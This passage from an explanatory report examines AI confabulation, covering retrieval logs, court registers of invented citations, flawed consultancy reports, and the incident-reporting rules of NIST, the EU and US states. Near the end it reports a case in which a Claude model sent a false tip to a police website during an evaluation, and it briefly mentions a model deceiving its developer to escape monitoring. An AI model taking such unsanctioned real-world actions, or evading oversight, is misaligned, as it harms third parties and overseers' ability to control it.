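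Software cannot settle the other questions as easily. Someone still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, and in tests of research assistants, the passage often did not support it. The source may also be wrong, or the quotation may omit important context. For example, the full sentence might be "One guidebook wrongly states that the bridge opened in 1931."

Attribution also does not show how the system arrived at its answer. Some systems could write an answer from memory and then search for a passage that agrees with it. This may not matter to a reader who wants to know whether the claim has support, but an investigator who wants to prevent the next error needs a retrieval log to trace how the system produced the answer.

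A good log records the user's question, each search, the results, the passages the software added to the model's input, and the answer. It also records the time, the model version and the settings. If a chatbot says a bridge opened in 1931 when it opened in 1928, the log can help explain the error.

| What the log contains | Likely cause of the error | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A passage about Alder Bridge that gives 1931 | The source was wrong | Use better sources |
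| A passage that gives 1928 | The model misreported it | Check claims against passages |
| A passage about another bridge that opened in 1931 | The search returned the wrong page | Improve the search |
| A link to the right page, but none of its text | The model never received the evidence | Open the page before answering |
| No search at all | The model answered from memory | Require a search or an abstention |

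In the HalluHard tests, for example, a full log would have shown whether GPT-5.2 had received the text of the PDFs it cited.

A log records what the model received, but it doesn't show whether that material influenced the answer, because a model can receive the right passage and still answer from memory. An investigator can test for influence by removing the passage and running the question again several times. If the answers stay the same, the passage probably made little difference. The test requires access to the same model version, which the provider may have withdrawn.

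Web pages change, so the log needs a copy of each passage. A hash alone would show that the page had changed but not what it used to contain. Keeping copies creates a privacy risk when the passages come from medical records or a pupil's work.

The operator usually controls the log and could alter it after a complaint. A reader who receives a false answer cannot inspect it. Signing each entry when the system creates it, as Content Credentials do for files, would make later changes detectable if an outside party held a copy of the signatures. It would not stop an operator from omitting information. In its appendix on incidents, NIST recommends logging, version histories and change records, but does not specify that a log should include the passages a model received.

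## Incident reports and the duty to disclose

A retrieval log can help an investigator explain an error, but the public will not learn of the error unless someone reports it. Courts are the largest source of public reports about confabulation because judges often explain in writing what a party did wrong.

### Invented cases in court

*AI Hallucination Cases*, compiled by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, lists court decisions from around the world that deal with AI-generated falsehoods. It includes cases in which a court discusses the use of AI more than in passing and finds or implies that a party relied on hallucinated material, usually a citation to a nonexistent case. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the alleged use of AI.

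*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and software that extracts and tags the details. The register had 2,334 cases in late November 2026, up from the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported eleven months earlier.

Vaquill, a legal data company, analysed the register on 12 October, when it had 2,184 entries, including 1,492 from the United States. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the US entries, and lawyers for 587.

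The best-known incident comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, decided in New York in June 2023. Two lawyers filed a brief citing at least six cases that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the supposed opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

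Most penalties are modest. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, 158 record a sum of money, with a median of $3,000, and 116 record a professional sanction. Many other entries record only a warning or an order to explain the error. One lawyer had to pay $1,000 and take a three-hour course on AI, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The largest sum, about $110,000 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, may include the other side's legal fees, because the register does not separate fees from fines. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a judge removed a California lawyer from a case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 in costs.

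Lawyers who admit the error early tend to fare better. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and said it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. Another appeals court made a similar remark in *Lnu v. Blanche*, where it suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. That court told lawyers who discover such an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and to disclose where the error came from. US courts already enforce something close to a duty for lawyers to disclose confabulations.

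Invented cases cause harm even when a judge spots them. New York judge Linda Kevins, quoted by AFP, wrote that they waste the time and money of the court and the other party, and may damage the reputation of judges falsely named as authors. Legal databases also have to decide how to represent authorities that do not exist, which UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses.

### Reports by consultancies and governments

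In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents. According to GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations*, an automated search of published reports flagged the KPMG report, and GPTZero, a detection company, then examined its 45 citations. Going Concern, an accounting news site, reported that only five citations pointed accurately to real sources. Another 28 altered the title or invented details of a real source, and 12 were too vague or flawed to trace.

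The text also contained false claims about named companies. For example, KPMG described Sara, an assistant at the airline Emirates, as a chatbot that could change bookings by itself, which it could not do, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-галюцинації знищили важливе дослідження* (2026). UBS called KPMG's claims about the bank factually incorrect. KPMG withdrew the report after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others objected, according to Constantin's *KPMG pulled its AI report* (2026).

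GPTZero has a commercial interest in such cases, but Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI* reports that the Financial Times verified the findings. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026), nobody has confirmed which AI system was involved in producing KPMG's report or how much it contributed. By the dates in that entry, GPTZero published its findings about seven and a half months after KPMG published the report. By then, InternetUA reports, some of the false claims had reached ChatGPT and Gemini, so withdrawing the report did not remove every copy of them.

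In 2025 Deloitte made similar errors in a report for which the Australian government had paid A$440,000. The Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed references to nonexistent papers and alerted the media. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte confirmed that some references were wrong and agreed to a partial refund. The government published a corrected version, which disclosed for the first time that Deloitte had used a generative AI system.

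TechSpot's *PwC just got caught trying to pass AI slop as authentic research* describes another case at PwC, which the Financial Times and other publications confirmed. Governments have had the same problem. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents.

Outsiders found the errors in the KPMG and Deloitte reports after publication. They could do so because the reports were public and had references to check. A consultant's private memo to a client could contain the same errors without any outsider seeing them.

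### Why a register gives no rate

These cases show that confabulations get into documents people rely on, but not how often. Suppose 10,000 court filings in one year contain an invented case. Opponents or judges notice 30% of them, courts mention half of those in written decisions, and the register's keeper finds 80% of the decisions. The register gains 1,200 entries. The next year only 8,000 filings contain an invented case, but opponents and judges are more alert and notice 50%. If the other two rates stay the same, the register gains 1,600 entries, a third more than the year before, even though such filings fell by a fifth.

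People can read the same register in opposite ways because nobody knows the real percentages. The register does not show how many filings used AI or how many errors went unnoticed. In December 2025 Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher, told Bloomberg Government that the problem was "metastasizing in size". Charlotin told Robert that there are not many cases, all things considered.

The number of cases may be falling, but it is also too early to be confident of this. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall to better models and tools. But these counts add up to only 1,390, while the register grew by 1,622 between late December 2025 and November 2026. If the quarterly counts cover the whole register, about 230 of the new entries were decisions from 2025 or earlier, which raised the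 total for those years by about a third. If late entries raised the third-quarter count by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, above the first quarter's current count.

Other collections have similar limits. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, and the number grew each year. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) combines confirmed, suspected and disputed cases. People representing themselves make up 64% of its entries and lawyers 18%, but Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors. Comparing them would require knowing how many filings each group made.

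Calculating a rate requires a denominator, such as all the citations in a sample of filings. Legal Theory Blog's *Sobel, Liu & Park on Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) summarises a study with such a denominator. Sobel, Liu and Park examined millions of US filings from 2015 to 2025 and found no spike in invalid case citations. About 6% of case citations were defective each year, including the years before ChatGPT.

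This does not contradict the registers. Suppose a court system receives five million citations a year, and human error makes 300,000 of them defective. If AI replaces 5,000 of the good citations with invented ones, the defective share rises from 6.0% to 6.1%, which is easy to miss among ordinary variation. In the scientific papers that Zhao and colleagues audited, well under 2% of references had no match, so a rise of a few tenths of a percentage point was much easier to detect.

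Sobel, Liu and Park also argue that courts should not treat a bad citation differently because AI wrote it, since an invented citation and a human error can look the same. This is reasonable for a court, which mainly needs to know whether the cited case exists and supports the argument. But someone trying to prevent similar errors also needs to know whether a chatbot produced the citation.

### What counts as an AI incident

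NIST defines an AI incident in an appendix to its 2024 profile. It is an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly contributes to one of these harms:

- injury or harm to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights
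- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list of harms does not include false information, so a confabulation is an incident only if it contributes to one of the listed harms. The words "indirectly contributes" make this condition easier to meet, and "harm to communities" could cover many cases. NIST adds that an incident can affect one person or build up across many people.

In 2024 NIST noted that no formal channels existed for reporting AI incidents. Public databases had begun to collect them, but the operators of each decided case by case what to include, and some based the decision on how much media coverage an incident received.

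NIST has since considered a narrower definition. At its May 2026 workshop, Raunak and Cihon (2026) proposed in *AI Incident Management* that attacks on AI systems be separated from harm that AI causes through misuse or malfunction. They listed hallucinations as an example of malfunction. But their working definition requires that the AI "caused harm", not merely contributed to it, and they suggested that the harms might be limited to areas such as national security and public safety. Very few confabulations would count as incidents under that limit.

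### Who has to report, and when

There are now several ways to report an AI incident. Some are voluntary collections that cover confabulation well, while the laws cover mainly disasters.

| Scheme | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Would an ordinary confabulation qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone, subject to editors' review | Alleged harm or near-harm involving an AI system | None | Yes, if somebody links it to harm |
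| OECD monitor | Nobody; software collects news stories | A story that the software classes as an incident or hazard | None | Yes, if the press covers it |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The provider | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases | Only if it leads to such harm |
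| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, the largest general-purpose models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |

The monitor in the second row, run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), accepts false information as a harm more readily than NIST's list suggests. OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) lists the KPMG case because misinformation spread. OECD's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Practice Lead to Court Sanctions and Fines* (2025) classes invented court citations as incidents because they mislead courts and breach professional and legal standards. OECD marks the monitor's summary of the KPMG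 case as AI-generated. The summary states as fact that AI produced the false citations, whereas the AI Incident Database treats this as unconfirmed.

The OECD also published a common reporting framework in 2025. It is a voluntary template with 29 criteria, such as the harm and the people affected, and is meant to make reports from different countries comparable. It sets no deadline and does not require anyone to report.

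In the EU, Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers normally have 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach of rights. These duties have not yet begun. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as grading students and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 55 separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

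California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report critical safety incidents. These include deaths or injuries resulting from the theft of a model or loss of control over it, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can also qualify if this greatly increases catastrophic risk. The law therefore may not require a report when a chatbot's false advice about a drug dose kills a patient.

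The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028. Audits could matter for reporting because, under these laws, the company is usually the first to judge whether an event is serious enough to report.

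### Three cases near the boundary

Suppose an AI tutor tells 5,000 pupils that dividing both sides of an inequality by a negative number leaves the inequality sign unchanged. In fact the sign must be reversed, so −2x < 6 gives x > −3. If each pupil then answers ten questions on the topic, and accuracy falls by 35 percentage points, as in the statistics experiment by Li and colleagues, the pupils will give 17,500 more wrong answers in total, but only 3.5 more each on average.

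This is a sizable educational harm, but the only category on NIST's list that might cover it is "harm to communities". The EU treats some educational AI as high-risk, including systems that evaluate what students have learned, but teaching a wrong rule would not normally count as a serious incident because it injures nobody and breaches no law on fundamental rights. SB 53 plainly doesn't cover it either. The error could be recorded in the AI Incident Database if a teacher submitted it, or in the OECD's monitor if a newspaper wrote about it.

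In the second case, a research assistant inserts a false reference into a medical review. The reference supports a claim that a drug is safe for people with kidney disease. A hospital then bases its guidance on the review, and a patient is harmed. Under NIST's definition, this is clearly an incident once the patient is harmed, because the AI system indirectly contributed to the harm. Before that, it is better described as a near miss. By the reasoning the OECD's monitor applied to KPMG, however, the published review might already count as an incident because it spreads misinformation.

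The definition of an incident greatly affects the count. Topaz and colleagues found 2,810 biomedical papers with at least one fabricated reference. If each of those papers were an incident, that audit alone would add more entries than Charlotin's register contains. If only papers that contributed to a patient's injury counted, the number might be close to zero, partly because injuries are hard to trace to a reference. EU law would probably not require the assistant's provider to report even the injury, since a general research tool is not normally a high-risk system. The developer of the underlying model might have to report it under Article 55, but only if the developer learned of the patient and the connection.

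The third case is a real one. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. Fortune reported that in July Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

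A false tip presented as true fits NIST's definition of confabulation, but the more serious fault was that the model sent it to the police. Since the tip went to spam, it seems to have caused none of the harms on NIST's list. If an officer had acted on it and questioned an innocent person, that could have counted as an incident affecting the person's rights. What happened does not appear to meet SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident, so Anthropic's disclosure seems to have gone beyond what that law required.

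The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A legal deadline like California's might not have helped much, because its 15-day limit starts when the developer discovers the incident. A company could take seven weeks to notice an error and another week to report it, and still meet the deadline.

### What a useful report would contain

Existing records often leave out the facts an engineer would need. In Vaquill's count of the 587 US entries involving lawyers, the AI tool is "Implied" in 321 and "Unidentified" in 145. Nearly 80% of the entries do not name the system, and even a named product may have run several models. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, presented at the May workshop, McGregor (2026) listed common data fields among the needs for NIST to address.

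For confabulation, a report could be quite short. The example below uses the invented tutor.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Prompt and context | "Solve −2x < 6." The pupil had asked for an explanation of each step. |
| Output | "Divide both sides by −2. The sign stays the same, so x < −3." |
| Correct answer and evidence | x > −3; the course textbook's section on inequalities |
| System | Product name, model version, date and time, settings, the tutor's standing instructions |
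| Sources retrieved | None; the system answered from memory |
| Repeat test | Wrong in 19 of 20 repeats and in 8 of 10 rewordings |
| Who relied on it | About 5,000 pupils received the rule; at least 3,100 later used it in an exercise |
| Harm | Wrong answers in practice; no effect on final grades found so far |
| Discovery | A teacher reported it 12 days after the first known case; the provider confirmed it the next day |
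| Correction | Provider fixed the lesson, told the schools and sent each pupil a corrected example; 4,200 pupils have opened it |

The prompt, output and sources help an investigator find the cause, as a retrieval log would. The repeat test shows whether the model makes the error consistently or occasionally, which affects the likely number of victims and the remedy. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) similarly recommends that organisations have standard procedures for reproducing and verifying incidents.

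The entry on reliance is the hardest to fill in. A provider can count how many pupils saw an answer but not how many believed it, though later exercises give some evidence, as in the example. For a research assistant, the provider may not know whether a reference ended up in a published paper, so the author or the journal would have to supply that information.

A correction also needs to reach the people who received the falsehood. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the invented cases from their filing but kept the statements of law those cases were cited to support. The court called this a cover-up and found that it was not a correction. A provider makes a similar mistake if it fixes its tutor for future pupils but does not tell the first 5,000 about the error.

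### The costs of reporting more

Requiring a report for every confabulation would be unmanageable. At the 5.8% rate of major errors that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2 Thinking, a service that gives a million answers a day would produce 58,000 reports daily. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would occupy about 1,200 people full time, even though most of the errors would have had no consequences.

A threshold would keep the number of reports manageable. Providers could file individual reports for errors that cause serious harm, affect many people or persist after a claimed fix, and could measure the rest by checking a random sample of answers. The tutor case would then qualify because it affected many people, even though no pupil was seriously harmed. But a provider would have to notice that thousands of separate conversations contain the same error, and a small company may not have the staff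 to look.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine case studies of incident reporting in safety-critical industries. It considers combining mandatory reporting above a threshold with voluntary reporting, and discusses near misses. Voluntary reporting would suit the police tip and the false medical reference, because investigators could learn from those errors before anyone was hurt.

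Privacy is a harder problem when reporting confabulation than when reporting many other software faults, because the prompt is often the most useful evidence and may contain private details. Removing a person's name may not be enough if other details identify them. One solution is to publish a short summary and restrict access to the full record, but this makes it harder for outsiders to check the provider's account.

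Liability discourages companies from reporting, since a detailed report could help somebody sue. A company that searches hard for errors will also have more to report than one that doesn't look. US pilots can report near misses to a confidential system run by NASA, which does not regulate them, and in return they get some protection from penalties. AI companies might be more open if they had a similar channel. Such protection should not cover claims by people who were harmed, or a company could use a report to avoid paying damages. The courts offer a simpler incentive by lowering penalties for those who disclose an error promptly and fully.

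Reporting deadlines also involve a trade-off between speed and accuracy. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, warns against deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. The Forum's members have an interest in longer deadlines because they would have to meet them, but an early report can indeed blame the wrong cause. The EU law handles this well by allowing an incomplete first report and a full one later. For the tutor, a first notice could tell schools within a day or two which rule the model got wrong and what the correct rule is, even if the provider needed a month to find the cause.

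More reporting would still not produce an error rate. The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies AI risks, notes that most incidents of harm from AI are not reported, and a legal duty to report would change that only for the types of harm it covers. NIST's (2026) review of how organisations monitor AI after release found repeated calls for guidance on incident monitoring and field studies. The two methods work best together. If the provider of an AI tutor also publishes the results of regular expert checks on random messages, schools can tell whether a rise in incident reports means the tutor has become worse or teachers have become better at noticing its mistakes.
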